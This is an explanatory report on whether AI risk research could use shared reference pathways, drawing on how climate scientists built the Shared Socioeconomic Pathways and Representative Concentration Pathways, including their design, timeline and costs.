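# Shared Reference Pathways for AI Risk Research

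## What a shared reference pathway is and why AI research might need one

A shared reference pathway is a description of how some part of the world might develop, which many researchers adopt as the starting point for otherwise separate studies. Climate researchers have worked from a set of these pathways for more than a decade. AI risk researchers mostly make their own assumptions about how fast the technology will improve, how widely it will spread and what governments will do about it. Changing only those assumptions can change a study's answer.

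Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how a US retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation would affect labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, in 2030. Based on their own expectations about AI, the economists gave a median answer of 0.5 percentage points. When they had to assume that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the answer was 1 point, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists and the policy were the same, but the estimated effect doubled. If two teams had published these figures separately, with their assumptions about AI in an appendix, most readers would have thought the teams disagreed about retraining.

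Published estimates are harder to untangle. Karger and colleagues cite a Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, and an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The OECD range compounds to roughly 4% to 14% over the decade. Some of the gap is to be expected because the two figures measure different things in different places. But each figure also depends on both a guess about what AI will be able to do and a guess about how fast firms will adopt it, and readers can't separate the two from the headline numbers.

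Researchers can appear to disagree when they are only using different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, describes an expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone who treated these as competing forecasts of the same event would see a 69-year disagreement that doesn't exist. The reviewers add that people with similar training who look at the same data sometimes reach very different conclusions. Common assumptions would therefore not produce consensus, but at best they would show what researchers still disagree about.

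### Scenarios, pathways and forecasts

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future may unfold, offered as a possibility, not a prediction. A pathway is the course of particular variables over time within a scenario, such as population or training compute year by year. Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues (2024), in *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios*, make much the same distinction, describing pathways as narrow and a scenario as a coherent whole that combines several of them. They also warn that climate researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

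A forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast from 14 January 2026. It predicted the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that the best AI system would complete half the time by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Anyone can score this forecast when the year is over, but a scenario can't be scored this way because it has no assigned probability.

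The two can work together. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked economists how likely each was. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. They also forecast economic growth assuming each scenario occurred, and their median forecasts for 2030 ranged from 2.0% a year under slow progress to 3.3% under rapid progress. Scenarios appeal to a divided field mainly because economists can answer these conditional questions even when they disagree sharply about how likely rapid progress is.

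Climate researchers generally don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the next round of scenarios for climate models. It requires only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. Its stated reason is that probabilities would rest on methods and subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share. When scenarios come without probabilities, users tend to supply their own. Meinshausen and colleagues describe the criticism that followed when people mistook a worst-case scenario with very high emissions for business as usual.

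A reference pathway, or baseline, is the future that researchers assume would happen without the policy or effect they are studying. For the retraining estimates, the economists compared a US economy with the programme to a baseline in which the government had adopted none of the survey's six proposals.

Comparability is the ability to tell whether two studies disagree because of their methods or because they assumed different futures. Karger and colleagues could measure something close to this because every economist had considered the same scenarios. Of the variance in the forecasts of 2030 growth, about 84% came from each forecaster's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would occur. These figures suggest that the dispute over AI's economic effects is mainly about economics, contrary to Cunningham's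 2025 conclusion that it was mainly about AI.

However, two economists who both answered for "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI capabilities. The written explanations suggest that those who departed from the scenario mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The scenarios also described only capabilities, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. Some of the 16.1% therefore probably reflects disagreement about how fast AI would spread, which a fuller scenario could have specified. If the finding is right, a baseline that specified only capabilities would remove very little of the disagreement about growth.

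Harmonisation means giving different models the same input assumptions before comparing their results. It asks for more than a shared story. A survey respondent can work from a paragraph of prose, but a model needs numbers, and two modellers who read the same paragraph may well choose different ones. (Climate researchers also use the word more narrowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues use it for lining up emissions scenarios with the same historical data in 2023.)

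The best-known attempt to give researchers a common set of futures is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five descriptions of how societies may develop over the century without climate change or climate policy. A researcher estimating crop losses and another estimating the cost of cutting emissions can start from the same SSP, and each then adds warming or policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that the SSPs remain in wide use. But AI researchers cannot simply borrow them. Researchers at the Mistra Geopolitics programme argue, in a commentary summarised by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), that the SSPs need to take better account of AI.

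### What an AI pathway would describe

An AI pathway would need to cover at least compute, capabilities, deployment and governance.

Compute is the informal word for computing resources. Its most convenient measure here is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It equals the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use, and the training time in seconds. A hypothetical run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and working at 40% of capacity for 100 days, would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A pathway could give the training compute of the largest model in each year. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs with predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. But training compute leaves out better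 algorithms, which get more from the same calculation, and the computing power that companies use to run models after training.

For capabilities the obvious candidate is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The standard figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator updates as it tests new systems. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. In its simplest form the curve is

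$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is exactly one half when $t = h$.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything a person does in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to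 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A pathway in which the horizon doubled at a fixed interval would therefore describe uneven progress, even though it would look smooth on paper.

Deployment means how widely people use AI systems, for what tasks and with how much autonomy. One measurable part is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which Karger and colleagues put at 3.35% for the United States in 2024. The economists' median forecasts for 2030 were 8.0% under slow progress, 12.9% under moderate progress and 24.2% under rapid progress. These forecasts give each scenario a number for deployment, but they don't measure autonomy.

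Governance is awkward to include in a pathway because it is often what a study sets out to test. Finding a variable is easy enough. The same survey included a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, at $50 per megawatt-hour above a threshold, and a pathway could state the rate in force each year. But someone who wants to know what such a tax would achieve needs a baseline without it, while someone who studies accidents in a world with the tax needs it included. The SSPs avoid this problem by leaving climate policy out, so that researchers can add it separately.

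Independent teams are unlikely to choose the same futures by chance when so many factors can vary. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI governance, describes a paper by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 47 possible values among them, which give 15,116,544 combinations. Most of those are surely implausible or uninteresting, but two teams that each pick four sensible combinations will still probably pick different ones. A common set would at least give them the same futures to study, even if the choice were somewhat arbitrary.

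### Three questions

Whether AI risk research should follow the climate example depends on whether common baselines make studies more comparable, what drawbacks they have, and whether the method would still work in a field that changes within months. Evidence can help answer all three questions.

The drawbacks of a common set of pathways include the labour of building it and its effect on research, since it directs a whole field towards some futures and away from the rest. Meinshausen and colleagues observe that scenarios not run in the large climate models receive little attention, if any.

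Climate scenarios illustrate the doubt about speed. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the last round ran from the first data in 2015 to the final climate model runs in 2020, by which time several of the projected years had already passed. Revision is also slow. IIASA, the research institute that led much of the numerical work on the SSPs, began that work in 2011 and lists updated population and GDP projections from 2025. The Scenario Evolution Process, a community effort to evaluate and update the SSPs, runs from 2026 to 2030.

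When Cotra made the forecast, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, about five weeks after making the forecast, Cotra considered it much too conservative. By May the evaluators were warning that their tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The newer test set includes longer tasks, so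 these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, at that rate task length would grow about tenfold each year, and about 100,000-fold over a five-year production cycle like the climate one. Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

The evidence on these questions is uneven. On comparability, the design of the SSPs explains how common baselines are supposed to help, but doesn't show that they do. Counts of published papers can show that researchers adopted the SSPs, but not that anyone compared the papers afterwards or learned anything by doing so. Experiments in which several teams run their models on the same inputs come closest to a real test, because they show how much of the spread in results disappears and how much comes from the models themselves. But results for energy models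 may not hold for models of AI.

The record of building the SSPs is good evidence of how much time and effort they took, but much weaker evidence of what researchers would have done without them, so it cannot settle whether the effort was worth it. Comparing the climate scenarios with later events gives some evidence of how long a baseline stays usable. A scenario that doesn't match later events has not failed in the way a bad forecast has, but a baseline far from what happened is a poor reference for measuring a policy's effects.

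Epidemic modelling and financial supervision are probably more instructive than climate research on speed, since organisers in both fields issue new common scenarios far more often. But both fields have advantages that AI risk research lacks. Epidemiologists can check their projections against hospital admissions within weeks, and banks cannot refuse their supervisors' scenarios. The AI scenario sets and economic models of 2026 are direct evidence of what AI researchers assume and how much their assumptions differ. Researchers won't know how a common baseline would affect those differences until several teams have used one.

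## How the climate framework is designed to make studies comparable

Several groups of climate researchers need scenarios for different reasons. Integrated assessment modellers, whose computer models link the economy, technology and the environment, estimate future emissions and the cost of cutting them. Climate modellers estimate how much the planet will warm. Other researchers study how the warming will affect harvests, coastlines or health. Estimates of costs and damage can't sensibly be combined if they assume different futures. The climate framework addresses this by dividing scenarios into separate parts for society, the climate and climate policy, so that each group can work on its own part and anyone can combine them later.

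### Working back from two outcomes

Most scenario writers begin with causes. The UN's climate science panel did this in the previous common set of scenarios for climate research, published in 2000. Its futures differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people put the economy or the environment first. That gives four different worlds, but two of them could still pose much the same problem for climate policy.

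The designers of the SSPs began by choosing two outcomes for the set to span: how hard a society would find it to cut its emissions (challenges to mitigation) and how hard it would find it to cope with a changed climate (challenges to adaptation). They then worked out what kinds of society would produce each combination. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015), which presents the resulting narratives, compares this to backcasting, a planning method that starts from an end state and asks what would lead to it. The end state in backcasting is often a goal, but some of the SSPs' end states are ones nobody would want.

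Challenges to mitigation are greater in a society that burns a lot of coal when it has no climate policy, because it has more emissions to cut, and in one with weak institutions or few technical alternatives, because it is less able to cut them. Challenges to adaptation depend on who and what is exposed to climate hazards, how badly a given flood or heatwave would harm them, and how well they could adjust. Neither axis includes the climate or the strictness of any target. For example, a low-lying city with poor housing faces high challenges to adaptation regardless of how far the sea rises.

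The writers then listed the features of society that seemed to drive the two challenges, combined them into a story, and revised the story until it fell in the intended part of the space. Much of this was expert judgment. O'Neill and colleagues treat the links between features and challenges as hypotheses for later studies to test, and they are less sure about adaptation than about mitigation.

### Five societies in words and numbers

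Four of the five pathways are at the corners of this space, and the fifth is in the middle. The urban shares in the table come from *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017), an overview of the finished set.

| Pathway | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation | People living in cities, 2100 |
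| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSP1 Sustainability | Low | Low | 92% |
| SSP2 Middle of the road | Medium | Medium | 80% |
| SSP3 Regional rivalry | High | High | 60% |
| SSP4 Inequality | Low | High | 92% |
| SSP5 Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low | 92% |

In SSP1, people gradually come to care more about equality and the environment than about growth for its own sake. Low energy demand and cooperation between countries make emissions easier to cut, and better schools, health care and institutions make people less vulnerable to climate change. In SSP3, by contrast, nationalism and worries about security lead countries to put up trade barriers and invest less in education and technology. Incomes grow slowly, international institutions are weak, and many regions keep relying on their own fossil fuels.

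The two axes also made the designers look for societies in which cutting emissions is easy and adapting to climate change is hard, or the reverse, which a single scale from good to bad might have missed. In SSP4, a small, internationally connected elite holds most of the power and has access to low-carbon technology, so it can cut emissions quickly. Most other people are poor, with little schooling and little help from institutions, and would struggle to adapt. SSP5 is a rich, well-educated world with strong infrastructure, and nearly everyone in it could cope with a good deal of climate change. But emissions are hard to cut because it got rich on fossil fuels and its energy demand more than triples over the century. The designers left open whether such mixed cases are less likely than worlds where both challenges rise or fall together.

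SSP2, the middle pathway, assumes that typical historical patterns continue. Scenario designers often recommend an even number of scenarios so that nobody can treat the middle one as the forecast. O'Neill and colleagues still included a middle pathway because users of earlier sets had singled out one scenario anyway. They add that SSP2 is no more likely than the others, though a name like "middle of the road" can lead readers to think it is.

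Models need numbers as well as stories, so demographers and economists also produced projections for each country. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and 12.6 billion in SSP3, while in SSP2 it peaks at 9.4 billion. Average income in 2100 is close to $140,000 a person in SSP5 and about $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Education influences both population and income. In SSP1 and SSP5, the average person in 2050 has about as much schooling as Europeans had when the researchers made the projections, but in SSP3 and SSP4 average schooling increases only a little.

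Modellers also need the stories behind the numbers. Three pathways have the same urban share, 92%, but for different reasons. In SSP1 people want compact cities because they are efficient, whereas in SSP5 rapid technological change allows large engineering projects that make cities attractive places to live. A modeller who used only the 92% figure could easily get the energy use wrong.

### A reference world without climate policy or climate damage

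The pathways assume a century with no new climate policies and no harm from climate change, which is odd if taken literally. In SSP5, people burn enormous amounts of coal, oil and gas but lose no harvests to the resulting warming. The designers wanted reference points, so they accepted that the pathways might be implausible as descriptions of the real future.

A baseline has to leave out whatever a study sets out to measure, whether that is the effect of policy or the damage from climate change. Someone estimating how much warming will reduce GDP needs GDP figures that don't already account for the damage, or they will count it twice.

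The pathways also leave out emissions, land use and the exact mix of energy sources, because the models are supposed to work those out. The designers couldn't ignore them entirely, since a pathway with high challenges to mitigation ought to lead to high emissions. As a compromise, they fixed the drivers, such as population, and let modellers calculate the consequences.

Deciding what counts as climate policy is harder. The designers classify a policy by its motive. For example, a rule that makes power companies buy renewable energy belongs in the SSP if the government's aim is to import less gas. If the government later tightens the rule to reduce emissions, the tightening is climate policy and belongs outside the SSP. Governments often have both motives, so some cases require judgment.

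Policies already in force cause a similar problem. The European Union had a carbon market before the SSPs existed, so a strict no-policy baseline would have been wrong about Europe from the start. One solution is to add a minimal package of existing policies to the reference run. The baselines that Riahi and colleagues describe do roughly this, including the climate policies in place at the time but no new ones. Such baselines become outdated as governments adopt more policies, and climate researchers have since moved away from them.

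### Radiative forcing as a common currency

For the climate side of the framework, the designers needed a measure that both economists and physicists could use. They chose radiative forcing, the change from pre-industrial conditions in the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. It is measured in watts per square metre (W/m²), and a positive value means that the planet warms.

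For carbon dioxide alone, a standard approximation is

$$F = 5.35 \ln\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

where $C$ is the concentration in the air and $C_0$ is the pre-industrial level, about 278 parts per million. Methane, soot and other pollutants have their own formulas, but all the answers come out in W/m², so researchers can add them up. They can also convert the total back into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect. By this formula, the equivalent of 450 parts per million gives about 2.6 W/m² and the equivalent of 650 gives about 4.5.

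Those two values are labels for two of the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), the shared trajectories of greenhouse gas concentrations used as inputs to climate models. The four pathways, RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, are named for their approximate forcing in 2100.

Forcing works as a shared measure because integrated assessment models produce it and climate models use it as input. Integrated assessment modellers use population and income to project emissions, then calculate the forcing those emissions cause. Climate modellers use that forcing to project temperature and rainfall, and don't need to know whether it came from a rich world with clean energy or a poor one with few cars. Since very different societies can reach the same forcing, a single set of climate simulations can serve many social scenarios. This also let climate modellers start work on the RCPs before anyone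 had finished the SSPs.

Two teams with identical emissions could report different forcing if they calculated it differently, so the organisers had to choose one method. Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Shared Socio Economic Pathways*, set out the protocol for the modelling teams. They aligned the teams' emissions in the starting year, then ran them all through one simple climate model, MAGICC. They also used MAGICC to recalculate the original RCPs. The forcing labels are approximate. Scenarios aimed at "6.0" end at about 5.5 W/m², and those aimed at "4.5" end at about 4.3.

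The same forcing level can still produce different climates, because climate models disagree about how much warming a given forcing causes. Forcing is also a global average, and air pollution and land use can change the local climate a great deal. All four RCPs assume that countries tighten their pollution rules as they get richer, but SSP3 has much dirtier air than any of them. A researcher who pairs SSP3 with an RCP simulation may therefore get the regional climate wrong even if the global forcing is right.

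### The matrix and the policies that fill it

The framework combines these parts in a table called the scenario matrix, with an SSP in each column and a level of forcing in each row. Each cell is a scenario that pairs one society with one amount of climate change. For each SSP, the modelling protocol has a reference run and targets of 6.0, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 W/m², which makes 25 cells.

The society stays the same down each column while the climate target gets stricter, so researchers can compare the rising cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cuts avoid. The forcing stays the same along each row while the society changes. A health researcher could ask, for example, how many more people would suffer from heat under SSP3 than SSP1 if forcing reached 4.5 W/m² in both.

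To get from a reference run to a stricter target, modellers have to assume some climate policy. Shared Policy Assumptions (SPAs) are common policy packages that researchers can add to an SSP. Each package describes the policy's goals, its instruments and the obstacles to carrying it out. When the row of the matrix already fixes the goal, the SPA only has to cover the rest, such as which countries take part and when. In the packages that Riahi and colleagues used, all countries cooperate from 2020 in SSP1 and SSP4. In SSP2 and SSP5, they move to global cooperation between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, the richer regions join between 2020 and 2040 and the poorer ones between 2030 and 2050. Policy in SSP3 also barely affects emissions from land use.

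Countries can also write their own shared policy assumptions. *Shared Policy Assumptions (SPAs)*, from the Swiss research institute WSL, describes a national set with four packages that differ in how ambitious the policy is and how deeply the state intervenes. A fifth, SPA0, contains only the climate policies in place in 2024, so researchers can compare the others with current policy. Shared packages for adaptation are much rarer.

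When the modellers filled in the matrix, the mitigation axis mostly worked as its designers had hoped. Reaching 2.6 W/m² took an average carbon price of about $9 a tonne in the main SSP1 run and about $25 in the main SSP5 run. (These are averages over 2010 to 2100, discounted at 5% a year, so they look low next to the prices the models reach late in the century.) No model in the 2017 overview could reach the target from SSP3, although the 2015 protocol had listed one successful run. Riahi and colleagues stress that a model's failure to find a solution indicates difficulty but doesn't prove that the target is impossible in the real world. They did not quantify the adaptation axis in the same way, so these results are evidence only for the mitigation axis.

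The gap between $9 and $25 reflects differences in policy and model as well as in society. Each figure comes from a marker scenario, the single model run chosen to represent an SSP for later users, and each SSP's marker comes from a different model. The policy packages also differ, because the teams chose them to reinforce each pathway's challenges. A cleaner comparison of SSP1 and SSP5 would use one model and the same policy package for both. The matrix makes this possible, but researchers still have to choose their runs carefully.

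### Basic pathways and extensions

The narratives and country projections make up the basic SSPs, which have just enough detail to tell the five worlds apart and provide inputs for global models. A study of irrigation in one river basin needs much more detail. Extended SSPs add it for a particular sector or region while staying consistent with the global narrative, and researchers have written them for topics such as public health, agriculture and air pollution. The designers separated basic from extended SSPs so that a small common core would be ready sooner and specialists could build on it without waiting for everyone else to agree.

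*Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 155 studies that developed regional scenarios. Most of the studies started with the global pathways and adapted them to their region. Extending the pathways this way makes them useful to more people, but also makes studies harder to compare. Two teams may use the same world population for SSP3 but make different assumptions about local government, farming and water rights. If their results differ, readers can't work out why just from knowing that both teams used SSP3.

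The basic pathways leave similar room for interpretation. The protocol gave modellers the same figures for population and GDP, but described energy and land use mainly in words such as "low", "medium" and "high". Teams could add their own assumptions as long as they didn't contradict these descriptions. This was deliberate, because fixing every input would have hidden reasonable disagreement about what each story implies. Two runs of the same SSP may therefore differ because of the models' equations or how the teams read the story.

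### What a common baseline can separate

A made-up example shows what the design can achieve. Suppose two studies estimate how many incidents a safety policy would prevent each year. Study A assumes 100 incidents without the policy and estimates 60 with it. Study B assumes 40 without it and estimates 30 with it. The policy prevents 40 incidents in study A and 10 in study B, so the published results differ by 30.

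If the effect is proportional, study A implies a 40% cut in incidents and study B a 25% cut. On a common baseline of 80 incidents, the policy would prevent 32 by A's method and 20 by B's, so the gap between the estimates shrinks from 30 to 12. One might attribute 12 of the original 30 to the methods and the other 18 to the baselines.

But that split depends on the choice of 80:

| Common baseline | Prevented, method A | Prevented, method B | Gap from methods | Rest of the original gap |
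| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| 80 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

With proportional effects, A's method gives a 40% cut and B's gives a 25% cut at any baseline, so the gap from methods is always 15% of the baseline. The share of the disagreement that comes from methods depends on the baseline, and is half at a baseline of 100 but a fifth at 40.

Even this works only if the effect is proportional. If the policy prevented a fixed number of incidents, 40 by A's method and 10 by B's, then moving both studies to a baseline of 80 would still leave a gap of 30. A reader with only the published figures can't tell whether the effect is proportional or fixed. The researchers could find out by rerunning their methods on the common baseline, which is a good reason to agree on one before doing the studies.

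The strongest objection to a common baseline is that it can make a field look more certain than it is. If both teams use a baseline of 80, their estimates run from 20 to 32 incidents prevented. If the true baseline could be anywhere from 40 to 100, the estimates should run from 10 to 40, but the common results would not show this wider range. If the true baseline turned out to be 40, both estimates would be twice as high as they should have been, and readers would have had reason to mistake their rough agreement for confirmation.

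Three teams of economists produced GDP projections for every SSP, and the organisers picked one team's as the marker. All the integrated assessment modellers then used it. Their reference runs for SSP2 end with forcing between 6.5 and 7.3 W/m² in 2100, but that range doesn't reflect disagreement about economic growth. It would probably be wider if the modellers had used different GDP projections. The ranges aren't strictly comparable between pathways, since six models ran SSP2 but only three ran SSP4.

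The usual remedy is to use several baselines, which is one reason there are five SSPs. In the example, running both methods at 40, 80 and 100 would show the gap between the methods at each level and the full range from 10 to 40. But several baselines cover only the uncertainty their designers thought to include. Among the SSP reference runs, only SSP5 reaches the forcing of RCP8.5, and SSP5 describes a rich society that can adapt easily, so none of the five combines the most extreme warming with a poor and vulnerable population. Riahi and colleagues suggested a version of SSP3 with faster economic growth to fill this gap.

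## How the climate pathways were built, how long it took and what it cost

Climate researchers spent about twelve years on the RCPs and SSPs, from the first planning group in 2005 to the published overview of the finished set in 2017. They drafted the five societies in about eighteen months, agreeing on a framework in November 2010, finishing basic narratives a year later and presenting the first numbers in May 2012. They spent most of the other ten years deciding who should do the work, preparing emissions data for climate models, and running the large models that turned the drafts into finished scenarios. A similar effort for AI could probably skip some, but not all, of these steps.

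### Three sets made to order

Climate modellers need figures for future emissions to project warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, took on the job of supplying them soon after its creation in 1988. It organised three sets of scenarios by 2000, then handed the work to researchers, who built the RCPs and SSPs. The dates and counts below come from *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme.

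| Set | Years of work | Scenarios or pathways | Models used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | 4 | 2 |
| IS92 | 1991–1994 | 6 | 1 |
| SRES | 1996–2000 | 40, including 6 markers | 6 |
| RCPs | 2005–2010 | 4 | 4, one for each pathway |
| SSPs | 2010–2016 | 5 | Many |

Each set took roughly a year longer than the one before, as the organisers involved more people and wanted the scenarios to serve more purposes. A small expert group wrote SA90 purely as input for climate models. IS92 was the first global set to cover the full range of greenhouse gases. For SRES, named after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the IPCC assembled 50 authors and invited other researchers to take part. They published a 600-page report and put all 40 scenarios in an online database.

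Under SRES, each group had to wait for the one before it. The authors wrote storylines, integrated assessment modellers turned them into emissions, and climate modellers turned the emissions into projections of warming. Only then could researchers who study harvests or floods use the results. Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï (2019), in *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action*, list this delay among the faults that the next design was meant to fix. Their history draws on documents, conferences and interviews with 15 modellers and experts.

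### The IPCC hands over the work

In 2005 the IPCC set up a 31-member task group on new scenarios, with nine members from integrated assessment teams. The following year the IPCC decided to stop producing scenarios itself and instead act as a "catalyst" while researchers organised the work. Supporters of the change argued that it would avoid a technocratic process and protect the IPCC's independence.

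The modellers had also lobbied for it. One of them told Cointe and colleagues that Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, had worried that "you do not have any funding and support". The modellers responded by announcing a new institution, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), which they had planned overnight. It formally began in 2007. Its founders were Nebojsa Nakicenovic of IIASA, Mikiko Kainuma of Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies, and John Weyant, who ran the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford.

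Much stayed the same after the handover. Nakicenovic and Kainuma had both played leading roles in SRES, and many of the same people carried on. The IPCC continued to sponsor meetings, and its next assessment report gave the modellers a guaranteed user and a firm deadline. Without those, so many teams probably would not have cooperated for so long.

Giving up central control may have made studies less comparable. The IPCC is the framework's most important user, but Pedde and colleagues report that different parts of its Sixth Assessment Report (published from 2021) used different scenario concepts and different generations of scenarios. They think more formal coordination could have limited this.

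### Working in parallel

The organisers replaced the sequential process with what they called the parallel process. They started from radiative forcing rather than from assumptions about society, so climate modellers could begin before anyone had written storylines about how society might develop.

At a meeting in the Netherlands in 2007, the researchers agreed to choose four published emissions scenarios, each leading to a different level of forcing. These became the RCPs. Four modelling teams then worked with climate scientists to put the data into a form that climate models could use. Under the plan, other researchers would write the SSPs while climate modellers ran the RCPs, and researchers would later use forcing to connect the two.

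The organisers used four published scenarios instead of creating new ones. These came from different models with different assumptions about population and economic growth, which the organisers did not harmonise. Researchers therefore could not treat the difference between RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 as the effect of climate policy, because the two scenarios also used unrelated projections of society. RCP2.6 suited negotiators because it was compatible with the goal of limiting warming to 2°C, but the organisers approved it only after an extra scientific check.

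The SSPs came out of a series of meetings that the University of Washington's *Background information* lists by date. At a workshop in Washington in February 2010, researchers discussed what kinds of socioeconomic futures they needed. They adopted the framework in Berlin that November, settled the basic narratives in Boulder, Colorado, in November 2011, and presented the first numbers in The Hague in May 2012. Integrated assessment teams then took about four years to turn the narratives and numbers into finished scenarios of energy, land use and emissions.

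Most of the SSP work began only when the RCPs were nearly finished, so the process was less parallel than its name suggests. The SSP work overlapped mainly with the climate runs. That overlap was still valuable, because it let the IPCC use new climate projections in its Fifth Assessment Report in 2013, about three years before the SSPs were ready.

For the sixth report, however, the organisers wanted climate runs based on the SSPs, with consistent assumptions about society, so climate modellers again had to wait for emissions data from the integrated assessment teams. The parallel process had shortened this wait once, by letting researchers postpone making the assumptions about society consistent with the climate runs.

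### Meetings, money and computer time

For several years the modellers met almost every other month, according to *Scenarios*. Some of these meetings were IPCC expert meetings, and many of the others were part of large research projects funded by the European Union. One such project, AMPERE, compared models' estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. Kriegler (2010), in *Assessment of Mitigation Pathways and Evaluation of the Robustness of Mitigation Cost*, planned six project meetings over three years, two workshops with outside users and a final conference.

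AMPERE involved 22 institutions and 17 models, according to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The project ran from February 2011 to January 2014, before the SSPs were finished. Its global models all used a United Nations population projection and a GDP scenario that the project produced. AMPERE's teams supplied 378 of the 1,184 scenarios in the database for the IPCC's fifth report. A comparison organised by the Energy Modeling Forum supplied another 362, so the two projects together provided more than 60% of the total.

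A total for the staff and money behind the SSPs is hard to find. Neither *Scenarios* nor Cointe and colleagues give one. The closest figure is for ADVANCE, an EU project to improve integrated assessment models. IIASA's record of the 2017 overview by Riahi and colleagues lists ADVANCE among the projects behind that paper. The EU contributed €5.7 million to ADVANCE, according to the Tyndall Centre's *ADVANCE* page. About €1.05 million of this went to the coordinator, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and CORDIS lists 15 other participants.

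That figure can't serve as an upper or lower limit for the cost of the SSPs, because ADVANCE also paid for much model development that had little to do with the SSPs, and other funders paid for parts of the SSP work. For example, the IPCC and the Dutch government sponsored the 2012 meeting in The Hague. The salaries of researchers who contributed during their normal working hours would also be very hard to trace.

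Funding for coordination was weaker than funding for research. When Cointe and colleagues studied the IAMC, it had no permanent budget and depended on what its member organisations could spare, so it could do little beyond communication and meetings. Funding for upkeep has been similarly precarious. idw, a German science news service, reports that an internal IIASA grant from August to December 2023 supported the SSP Extensions Explorer, a tool that collects published additions to the SSPs.

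Computer time also limits how many futures climate researchers can study in detail. Integrated assessment models need so little of it that their users could contribute those 1,184 scenarios to the fifth report, while climate modellers had four to work with. In the next round the organisers specified eight and asked modelling groups to run four of them first.

If 30 groups each ran one scenario three times from 2015 to 2100, they would simulate 7,650 years in total. Each simulated year takes more computation when the model is more detailed. Halving the distance between points on a model's horizontal grid quadruples the number of points and requires time steps about half as long, so the computation increases roughly eightfold.

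The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates the climate runs, gives an example from the top of the cost range in *CMIP and the growing cost of climate simulations* (2026). A model with kilometre-scale detail needs about 1.2 million core-hours (hours of work by a single processor core) for each simulated year, which costs roughly €25,000 at €0.02 per core-hour. A single run of an 85-year scenario would cost about €2 million, although ordinary scenario runs use much coarser grids and cost far less.

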